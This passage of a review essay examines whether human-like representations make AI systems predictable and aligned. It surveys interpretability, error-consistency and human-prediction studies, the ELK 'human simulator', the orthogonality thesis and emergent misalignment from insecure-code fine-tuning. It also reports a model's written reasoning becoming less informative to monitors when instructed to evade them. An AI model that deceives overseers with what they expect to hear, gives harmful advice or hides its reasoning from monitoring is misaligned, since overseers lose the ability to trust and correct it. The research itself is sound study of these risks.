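3. In later layers, a further group of heads finds the word that plays this role in the unfinished example.

To check the second stage, for instance, Yang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word had role A in one and role B in the other. They then copied a head's activity from one prompt into the other. If the head represents the role rather than the word, the model's answer should shift to the word with the other role. This happened for a small set of heads. Removing the most important heads from any one stage quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. When they removed less important heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove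 nearly all of them to get the same effect.

This is strong evidence about how the model completes these sequences, but weaker evidence that it reasons as people do, because the study had no human participants and the symbolic theory of human thought is itself disputed. The heads that predict the next role are largely the same ones that get high patching scores (the correlation was 0.82). But in the closely related Llama-3.1-70B, the EEG study by Pinier and colleagues found almost no relation between patching scores and brain scores (0.03). The two studies used different puzzles, but their results suggest that the heads responsible for abstract processing are not the ones that most resemble this EEG signal.

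Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, give a very different account of everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible completions. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. It should get colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79 percent of people said so. When the scenario used a stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1 percent said it would get colder.

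People were right 71 percent of the time overall. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their wrong answers when they saw the same questions again. The models also did poorly on the kinds of scenario that people found difficult. Gemma-4-12B fitted the human data best, and its accuracy across question types had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the heads responsible. They changed one word at a time in each scenario. Some changes, such as "north" to "south", should alter the answer, while others, such as "painting" to "mountain", shouldn't. They patched each head's activity from the changed scenario into the original to measure whether the head responded more to the abstract relation or to the particular content.

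Removing the content-sensitive attention heads made the model's pattern of successes and failures much less like people's. Removing the heads that encoded abstract relations had less effect than removing random heads. The result held across 15 models, and Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that pattern matching makes models resemble people.

The ablation provides evidence about the models, but the claim about people rests only on people's answers. Removing the content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more than the other removals did, so part of the lost resemblance may be due to general damage. A system can also be sensitive to irrelevant content for more than one reason. For example, someone who misreads "table" as "stove" because stew belongs on a stove can give the same wrong answer as someone who reads the word correctly but reasons badly.

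Both accounts of the models may be right. A model given random words can use only the abstract pattern, but one given an example about a stew can also draw on a great deal of useful knowledge. Yang and colleagues also found that their symbolic heads kept some information about the particular words, and suggest that this could explain why content affects models' reasoning. They point out that content affects people's reasoning too.

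DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent of the everyday scenarios right and GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, but both matched people's pattern of mistakes less closely than weaker models did. Gemma-4-12B, which matched that pattern most closely, got only 61 percent right.

People and reasoning models can also be compared by how much effort they spend on a problem. De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that problems on which the models write more tokens (pieces of text) before answering tend to take people longer. This comparison goes beyond whether the answers agree, and it doesn't require looking inside either system. But different methods can take longer on the same problems, as the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort both do on longer lists.

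### Agreement in mistakes

Correct answers tell researchers little about how a system works, because any two accurate systems will agree most of the time. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020, corrects for this. Let $p_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_A$ and $p_B$, independent errors would give

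$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B)$$

and error consistency is

$$\mathrm{EC} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. They would be expected to both be right or both be wrong on 68 pictures by chance. If they are both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and error consistency is 0.5. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

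Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, point out that this measure ignores which mistakes the systems make. One system might mistake a bear for a cat while another mistakes it for a book. They propose misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems choose the same wrong label for the items both get wrong, with the same kind of correction for chance. In the example, suppose the person and the network choose the same wrong label for 9 of the 12 pictures, when chance would give 4. The score is then (0.75 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.63.

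Error consistency and misclassification agreement can give different results. Xu and colleagues found pairs of systems with high error consistency that chose quite different wrong labels on badly distorted pictures, where both systems often fail. Misclassification agreement is also unreliable when systems are very accurate, because they make too few shared mistakes.

Across a large set of altered pictures, pairs of networks were the most similar, pairs of people were usually in between, and pairs of a person and a network were the least similar. This fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that networks' judgements correlate more with each other than with a person's.

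Xu and colleagues also checked whether systems that make similar mistakes have similar representations. Within a single data set, pairs with similar mistakes usually had high CKA scores too, and the correlations were strong. On one set of hard photographs, a network called Inception differed from other convolutional networks both in its representations, as measured by CKA, and in its mistakes, as measured by misclassification agreement. The difference in mistakes was mostly not visible in error consistency.

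These comparisons of mistakes and representations all used pairs of networks, because the data set had no recordings of people's brain activity. Networks with similar designs and training data may well have similar representations and make similar mistakes without one causing the other. It is therefore still unclear whether a network that represents things more as people do also makes mistakes more like theirs, and Xu and colleagues call for studies that include people.

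### Separating shared features from shared computation

Two systems can represent the same features and still use them differently. Suppose a person and a robot represent in exactly the same way whether a lizard is alive and whether it is indoors. The person carries a lizard away only if it is both alive and indoors, while the robot carries it away if it is either.

| Situation | Person | Robot |
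|---|---|---|
| Live lizard in the kitchen | Carries it away | Carries it away |
| Live lizard in the garden | Leaves it | Carries it away |
| Plastic lizard in the kitchen | Leaves it | Carries it away |
| Plastic lizard in the garden | Leaves it | Leaves it |

A test that used only live lizards in kitchens and plastic ones in gardens would show identical representations and decisions. Testing both kinds of lizard in both places would reveal the difference. But two systems could agree in all four situations and still reach their decisions in different ways, so they might decide differently in a fifth. An experiment to rule this out would need several steps.

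1. Choose items in which the relevant features vary independently, so that a network that uses scales can't pass for one that uses life.
2. Record people and the network on the same items, and predict each from the other to find the features they share.
3. Change one shared feature inside the network by patching in activity from another item, and record how its answers change. Show people the same item with only that feature changed, and record how their answers change.
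4. Check whether the two sets of changes match, including for combinations of features that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Remove the shared features from the network, and separately remove other parts until its accuracy falls by the same amount. If the shared features matter for human-like reasoning, removing them should make the network's remaining answers less like people's than the other removal does.

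Experiments on people would still be less precise, because changing a picture affects everything a person does with it, while patching can change one signal at one stage in a model. Researchers could add time limits or brain stimulation, but neither acts on a single feature.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a demanding standard, in which a model's behaviour and internal activity must both differ from a brain's by no more than one brain differs from another. Passing would not show that the matching activity produces the matching behaviour, so the experiment also needs patching and removal.

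Pinier and colleagues came closest to this design, since they compared people and models on the same task and then altered the models. But they measured how many puzzles the altered models got right, not whether the models' mistakes became less human. A head that helps a model make the same mistakes as people could lower its accuracy, and they would have counted that head as unimportant.

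## Can people better predict and understand systems that represent the world as they do?

A family that has watched its robot carry a lizard outside will probably expect it to do the same with a frog. Without looking inside the robot, they assume that it treats similar things similarly, by their own sense of what is similar. They will probably be right if the robot also represents lizards and frogs as alike, but if it sorts things by whether they are scaly, what it does with the frog will surprise them.

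People predict what a system will do by generalising from what they have seen it do, so their predictions should be more accurate when the system generalises as they do. But they could predict its outputs without understanding the reasons for them. A family might always predict correctly when its robot will rescue a lizard, without knowing whether the robot does so because lizards are alive or because people praise it afterwards. The reason would matter when nobody was home, because a robot that acts for praise might then leave the lizard.

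### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people who have seen a model answer one question revise their expectations about another. They call the rule people follow the human generalisation function. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles.

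Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, so in later rounds the researchers favoured pairs that probably would. BERT, a small language model trained on the examples, predicted which pairs changed people's beliefs with a score of 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. A baseline that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46 percent of the time) than after a right one (32 percent).

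These inferences can fail badly. People who saw Llama-2 70B work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, which it then got wrong.

A more capable model can therefore be less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who correctly judges what the first model can do gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The same user might conclude that the second model can do all mathematics, give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and get wrong answers to a third of them.

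To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's expectations with

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is the person's estimate that it will. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to doubting the answers that turn out wrong. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is 50 percent when $\alpha$ is 1 and 99 percent when $\alpha$ is 99. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. These are four of the eight models.

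| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

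The reversal is real but small. At the 99 percent threshold, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions that the model got wrong. Their estimated confidence on those questions was therefore a little over 60 percent for every model, with a difference of only about one point between models. GPT-4's lead at the 50 percent threshold may not mean that people forecast it better. A model that was right 80 percent of the time would score about 0.57 (0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38) even if people gave every question the same 62 percent confidence. The table is better evidence that people couldn't spot any of these models' mistakes than that they misjudged GPT-4 in particular.

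The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates, and the original participants didn't know which model they were judging. The models all came out by the end of 2023, and people may have learned more about language models since. Nobody measured how human-like the models' representations were, so the study shows how people generalise but not whether they would be right more often if the representations were human-like.

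### Expecting a machine to choose as a person would

When a question has no correct answer, people seem to predict that an AI will choose as a person would. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy. The same people then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's.

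Individuals' predictions also leaned towards their own choices. People who chose to give away more tended to predict that GPT-4o would give away more. People with more experience of such systems were no more accurate. When participants predicted other people's choices, their predictions leaned towards their own choices about as much but were substantially more accurate.

He and colleagues describe both habits with one formula. If a person would choose $a$, people on average would choose $\bar a$, and the machine's choice differs from that average by $b$, the person expects the machine to choose

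$$\rho a + (1-\rho)\bar a + r b$$

A person with $r = 1$ and $\rho = 0$ predicts exactly what the machine does. Suppose instead that $\rho$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.2, and that the person would give away 40 dollars, in a group that gives 50 on average. If the machine gives 80 dollars, this person expects it to give 51.

This is indirect support for human-like machines, because people already expect machines to choose as humans do, and a machine that did so would need less explaining. But the benefit is limited because people tend to expect the choices they would make themselves. Two people with different preferences will expect different things from the same machine, so it will surprise at least one of them.

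Partly aligning a machine with people can even harm them. Suppose someone who wants what the average person wants can do a job themselves at a loss of 4, or delegate it to a machine at a loss equal to the square of its deviation from what they want. Suppose also that they expect only half of that deviation ($r = 0.5$). If the machine is off by 5, they expect it to be off by 2.5, for a loss of 6.25, so they do the job themselves and lose 4. If developers reduce the deviation to 3, the person expects a loss of 2.25, delegates the job and loses 9. He and colleagues show that better alignment can hurt people in this way whenever they overestimate how well aligned the machine is. This result is theoretical, since nobody in the experiment delegated anything.

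There is also some evidence on whether machines' traits go together as people's do. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) examined how training a model to show one trait changes its other traits. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 forecast these changes without seeing any results. When it assumed that traits go together as they do in human psychology, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual changes. Forecasts with no set theory did about as well, at 0.34 to 0.35, so assuming human psychology gave no advantage. The changes seen in other models predicted the results better than any of these forecasts. People might forecast better or worse than the language model did.

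### Errors that people can learn to expect

People can learn where a machine fails even if no person would fail there. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with a game in which an AI system called Marvin judged whether each object on an assembly line was defective. Players either accepted Marvin's judgement or pressed a button to get the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when Marvin was more than 80 percent likely to be right.

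The researchers chose the defective objects at random, so players couldn't judge the objects and could earn money only by working out when Marvin failed. For one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. The player learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour made no difference.

Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of failures. Players earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on either of two combinations. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider.

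Random failures were even harder for players to learn. When Marvin failed on 85 percent of the objects that fitted the pattern and none of the others, players still improved with practice. When it also failed on 15 percent of the other objects, only about half of the players chose the better action, even late in the game. But in that version, accepting Marvin's judgement on an object outside the pattern earned only one cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a cautious player lost little. Each condition had only 25 players. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove careless players, which may make people look better at learning the patterns than they are.

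A system's errors can look random to someone who doesn't represent what causes them. Bansal and colleagues call this representation mismatch. Suppose a robot fails to recognise lizards on mossy backgrounds, and its owners notice only the animals. They see the robot recognise a lizard one day and miss an identical one the next. If they also paid attention to the moss, they could predict every failure.

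The experiment showed that simple errors are easier to learn, but it didn't compare human-like features with alien ones. A rule about small circles, for example, is simple but not human-like. Developers could therefore make a system more predictable by making its failures simpler, or by keeping them the same from one version to the next. Earlier work by Bansal and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that a more accurate update could make the person and the machine do worse together if it introduced errors where people had learned to trust the old version.

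*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the central claim. It proposes that people can predict an algorithm only if it meets three conditions. The examples are invented.

- **Available.** People readily think of the concept it uses. Ranking posts by how angry they are would qualify, but ranking them by how often they use the letter "e" would not.
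- **Compact.** The concept is a single idea, not a mixture of anger, length and the time of day.
- **Aligned.** The algorithm applies the concept as people do. An algorithm that measured anger by counting exclamation marks would often fail this condition.

The study randomly assigned 1,250 people to see political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no explanation of how the algorithm worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. They were most accurate when the algorithm met all three conditions, even if it ran on a large language model. When it failed one or more, their accuracy was close to chance, even if the algorithm simply counted terms.

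This is good evidence that agreement about a concept helps people predict how a machine will apply it, and that complexity alone needn't stop them. Popowski and colleagues compare their third condition to representational alignment, but it is closer to behavioural alignment because it concerns how the algorithm applies a concept, not its internal activity. They point out that people can probably predict which posts a language model will call political even though the model and the brain are built very differently. They also claim that the three conditions are all that prediction requires, but one kind of ranking task is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

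### Changing the representation itself

*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) varied how closely a machine's representation matched a person's. In the study, 480 people learned categories from a machine teacher. Each person saw a grid of either blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs arranged by body shape. Every item belonged to a hidden category, which filled either a quarter of the grid or a column. The teacher labeled one item from each category, and the person had to label the rest.

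The teacher chose its examples using its own copy of the grid, on which the researchers had swapped some of the items. It picked the item closest to the centre of each category. If many items had been swapped, an example at the centre of a category on the teacher's grid could lie at the edge of that category on the person's grid, next to items of another kind.

People generally learned more from teachers whose grids were more like theirs. The pattern was less clear when categories were arranged in columns, an arrangement many people didn't expect. In these conditions, the correlation between alignment and accuracy across six levels of alignment was 0.86 for dinosaurs and 0.59 for blank squares, though the result for blank squares could easily be due to chance (p = 0.221).

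The study also reports that a teacher's alignment can make up for its errors. People did about as well with an error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 as with one that had an alignment of 0.8 but was wrong 40 percent of the time. But the researchers simulated these error rates after the experiment, so no participant learned from an error-prone teacher.

Filling in the grid is a kind of forecast, since anyone who got every item right had also predicted every label an error-free teacher would give. However, all error-free teachers would have given the same labels, and their alignment affected only which examples they showed. The result therefore suggests that a machine with human-like representations can choose better examples for people to learn from, which could include examples of its own behaviour. It doesn't show that the machine's decisions are easier to predict when someone else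 chooses the examples.

In simulations, the researchers also let teachers adapt to a class of students who represented the items differently. Average accuracy fell quickly as the class grew, then levelled off. A robot that serves a whole family may face the same problem, because examples that make sense to one person may mislead another.

A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that changes how human-like a network's representations are and then measures how well people predict its behaviour. This is a serious gap, because the central claim is that human-like representations make a network easier to predict. Lampinen and Greff present the AligNet models as a step towards "more intuitive and trustworthy AI systems", but nobody in the tests had to predict what the models would do.

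The missing experiment would not be hard to design.

1. Train one version of a vision model on human similarity judgements and another on the same judgements in shuffled order, so that both get the same amount of extra training. Choose versions that are equally accurate.
2. Show people a random sample of one version's decisions, then ask them to predict its answers to new pictures.
3. Score the pictures that the model gets wrong separately. Otherwise, someone who assumes that the model is always right will predict 80 percent of the answers of a model that is 80 percent accurate, without knowing anything else about it.
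4. Ask people which feature they think caused an answer, then change that feature and see whether the answer changes. This would test whether they understand the model as well as predict it.

Researchers could also check whether each person is best at predicting the models most similar to them. *TUX* (2026) offers one way to measure that similarity. It had 241 people and a set of AI agents sort items under shared headings, then scored how closely each person's placements matched each agent's.

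### Reading a machine's concepts

Developers can try to make a model's reasons visible by building it around concepts that people use. A concept-based model first estimates a set of named features, then bases its decision on them. For example, a robot might estimate whether a thing is alive and whether it is indoors, and carry it outside only if both are true. If the robot tried to carry a plastic lizard outside, its owner could see that it had wrongly marked the toy as alive, correct that feature and get a new decision.

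*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested such explanations and corrections with experts and lay people. Both made participants and the model agree more often. But agreement is only weak evidence of understanding, because a person who corrects a feature pushes the model towards their own answer, and an explanation can persuade someone who would have been right to disagree.

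The names of the features also need checking. A feature labelled "alive" might respond to scales instead, and people who trusted the label would misunderstand the model while believing they could see its reasons. People can help check. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) scored how well features matched across different domains and found that people significantly preferred the matches with good scores to those with bad ones. This kind of comparison may be more useful for understanding than a single similarity score for a whole layer, because it identifies which features two systems share.

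Language models aren't built around named features, but some of their internal activity may be readable in words. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reported finding such activity with a method called the Jacobian lens. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, the method measures how a pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these representations the J-space, and Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that it lies in a band of intermediate layers.

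In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space has a causal role in some tasks, although its activity is smaller in magnitude than that of other representations. When the researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, the model still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

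This gives researchers a partial view of the steps between a question and an answer. It is stronger evidence than a resemblance to human concepts, because blocking the J-space changed what the model could do. But fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly bypass the J-space, so much of what happens in the model remains hidden. Even when people can read a word there, the model may not share their concept of it. "Lizard" could be active in a model that places lizards close to leaves, and someone who read the word would still make the wrong prediction about the frog.

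Models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer may still be hard to follow. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that this text had become less informative to monitoring systems in the case of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring. It says that keeping such reasoning open to monitoring remains a core goal. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would extend a design used in Astra until people could not follow models' reasoning at all.

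A model can thus use human words fluently while its text reveals less about how it reached an answer. Astra's representations may still be no less human than those of earlier models, since written reasoning can become less informative for other reasons.

### Answers that match what people would believe

If people can't read a system's reasons, they could ask it what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains how this could go wrong even if the system knows the answer. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Tampering with the camera could also make the video look good, so the developers want to ask the AI whether the diamond is really there.

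They add a component called a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer these cases correctly. A direct translator puts the predictor's conclusion about the diamond into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer.

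| What happens to the diamond | What the video shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

The first two cases can be in the training data. The third can't be if the fake is good enough, because people would give the wrong answer. The honest reporter and the human simulator then do equally well in training. If people make mistakes in labelling the data, training will favour the human simulator, because it copies the mistakes.

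The problem is harder if the predictor's ontology, the things and categories it uses to model the world, differs from people's. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead represent what is at every point in space. Translating between these is simple, because the reporter can find the point where the diamond is and check which human description fits. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy differences, where people can't recognise the predictor's categories as more detailed or more abstract versions of their own.

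One proposed solution is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a translator needs only a rule for each concept. Suppose the simulator takes 1,000 lines to write down and there are 50 concepts to translate. If each concept takes 5 lines, the translator takes 250 lines and the penalty favours it. If the predictor's ontology is so alien that each concept takes 100 lines, the translator takes 5,000 lines and the penalty favours the simulator instead.

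Shared representations should help here because they shorten the translation from the system's terms into human ones. This may be the best theoretical argument that human-like representations would make a powerful system easier to understand. The argument also applies to honesty, because a short translation makes training more likely to produce a reporter whose answers match what the system has worked out.

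But representing the world as people do is different from representing what people believe about it. A system trained on a lot of human data may learn to do both. If the predictor already contains a good model of people's beliefs, the reporter doesn't need its own. In the example above, the simulator might then take 100 lines instead of 1,000, fewer than even the short translator. Christiano and colleagues don't make this exact calculation, but it follows from their argument that training can favour whichever reporter is simpler.

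They do describe a case in which human beliefs are easier to work out than the truth. Suppose developers reward the reporter for relying on early stages of the predictor's reasoning, before it has computed what the camera will show. A thief fakes the video first, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that stage, the predictor may not have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe. The reporter can use that prediction alone to answer "yes" when asked whether the diamond is safe.

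Other remedies have similar weaknesses. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict or depend more on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the situations a person would consider possible. These are worst-case arguments about imagined systems, and they don't show how often real training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether differences in ontology made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

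The human simulator also shows a problem with using predictability as the measure of success. People could predict its answers almost perfectly, because it always says what they would have believed. If the robot's owners look round the kitchen and see no lizard, they will expect it to say there isn't one, and a human simulator will say so even if the robot has worked out that the lizard is behind the fridge. To find out whether shared representations help people understand a machine, researchers would have to test it on questions that people get wrong and the machine can get right.

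## Does representing human values lead a system to act on them?

A system could represent human values accurately without acting on them. A successful con artist knows what people want, what reassures them and what they would object to if they found out, and uses that knowledge to deceive them. A machine could likewise use its knowledge of human values only to predict or manipulate people while it pursued something else.

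### Knowledge and motive

This objection usually comes from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean one that a system pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is a highly intelligent system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

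Even a very intelligent system might not come to believe that human values are right, or might not act on that belief. Bostrom cites David Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, a system could have other desires strong enough to override them, or it could plan extremely well without ever forming those beliefs.

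*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an AI that people ask to make them smile, and that does so by acting on their facial muscles. The AI may well know that they wanted to be happy, but its goal is to make them smile.

A small calculation shows how two systems can share this kind of knowledge and act differently. Suppose a household robot chooses the action $a$ with the highest score

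$$U(a) = w\,A(a) + G(a)$$

where $A(a)$ is how much the family would approve, which the robot represents perfectly, and $w$ is the weight it gives to their approval. $G(a)$ is how well the action serves its other aim, which is to clear the floor quickly.

| Action | Approval $A$ | Speed $G$ | Score if $w = 1$ | Score if $w = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the lizard outside | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
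| Step on the lizard | −2 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

The robot carries the lizard outside only if $w$ is above 0.5. Comparing how two such robots represent approval would reveal no difference, even if one rescued every lizard and the other stepped on them all.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which systems are possible. It refutes the claim that accurate knowledge of human values guarantees good conduct, but it doesn't establish how often training produces systems that have this knowledge and still behave badly. Bostrom also allows that a digital copy of a whole human brain might inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later changes could corrupt them. Such a copy would reproduce far more of a person than a vision model trained to group lizards with dogs.

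### Making human values the target

The most direct reply to the objection is that if a system already represents what people want, developers might be able to make that its goal. John Wentworth, whose natural abstraction hypothesis is that machines will find many human concepts unaided, gave this reply in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He calls the strategy "Just Retarget the Search" and describes three steps.

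1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever developers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Rewire that process so that its goal is the chosen concept.

In the robot example, developers would replace $G$ with $A$. This would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that training leaves a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Developers would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth guesses that user intention would be easier to express in a system's own terms than human values would be. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

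The strategy needs good tools for reading a network's activity, and it makes two assumptions. The first is that the network has a usable concept of the target. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a 2024 essay, objects that systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires, so a system might have the concepts people care about in a form too imprecise to use as targets. For example, a robot trained to clean floors may need only a rough idea of what upsets the family. A powerful search guided by that idea could find an action that is perfectly acceptable by that standard but still horrifies them.

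The strategy also assumes that the system has a general search process that would work just as well for a different goal. In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts this. A system can't examine every possible plan, so it may consider only a few and choose among them. Its behavior then depends mostly on which plans it considered, and changing the goal wouldn't necessarily change those. Another commenter gives the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Someone could change its goal from winning to keeping as many pawns as possible, but its shortcuts for judging positions, including its tables of solved endgames, are all designed for winning.

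Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide whichever exit someone wants to reach. He also points out that people can take on very different tasks at work, from finding housing at short notice to moderating debates. Shah eventually accepts that a system could be built to suit the method, but still expects real systems to rely more on habits specific to their training. They disagree about how trained networks plan, which argument alone can't settle.

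Experiments, most of which grew out of an accidental finding, have tested a cruder approach than Wentworth's proposal. Researchers have found directions in a language model's activity that make its behavior better or worse, without finding a search process or giving it a new goal.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

Betley and colleagues first reported the accident in February 2025. Their fuller study, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* the next January. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Each answer contained only code, with a security flaw that no comment mentioned. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as the researchers expected.

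But the fine-tuned model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told someone fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman, and told someone who was bored to look for expired medicines to take. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1.

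Betley and colleagues compared these models with three others.

- Models that they trained in much the same way on secure code.
- Models that they trained to comply with harmful requests.
- Models that they trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for instance for a class.

None of the three became similarly misaligned. The last comparison is the most informative because the code was the same but implied different things about the assistant. In one case the assistant was helping with a lesson, and in the other it was quietly harming someone who trusted it. The researchers suggest that the model learned from this apparent intent as well as from the code.

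The insecure-code models still usually refused openly harmful requests, which suggests that they could still identify such requests as harmful, even though they volunteered harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. This is only indirect evidence of a gap between what the models represent and how they act, since refusal could be a habit triggered by certain wording. The 20 percent figure also isn't a rate for everyday use. The researchers selected the questions, used GPT-4o itself to judge the answers, and acknowledge that these tests may not predict harm in practice.

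### Features that act like characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activity.

1. They recorded 2.1 million features while the model answered 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice.
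2. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They steered the original model with each one, by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity, and kept the ten that most increased misalignment while leaving the answers coherent.
4. They looked at the texts that activated these ten features most strongly to see what each represented.

The most effective feature was one the researchers call a "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. It was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they rewarded reasoning models for bad answers, the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a character, such as a "bad boy". The rewards were single numbers, not examples of villainous speech, so the researchers suggest that training drew on a character the model already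 represented.

The change was also easy to reverse. After the insecure-code training, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment completely. So few examples could hardly have taught the model human values from scratch. More plausibly, the model still represented acceptable conduct, and the examples made it act on that representation again.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of analysis on four smaller open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and another on good advice from the same field. By comparing the two copies, they could ignore features that had changed only because of the subject matter. Training on the harmful advice strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" characters, and weakened those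 for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

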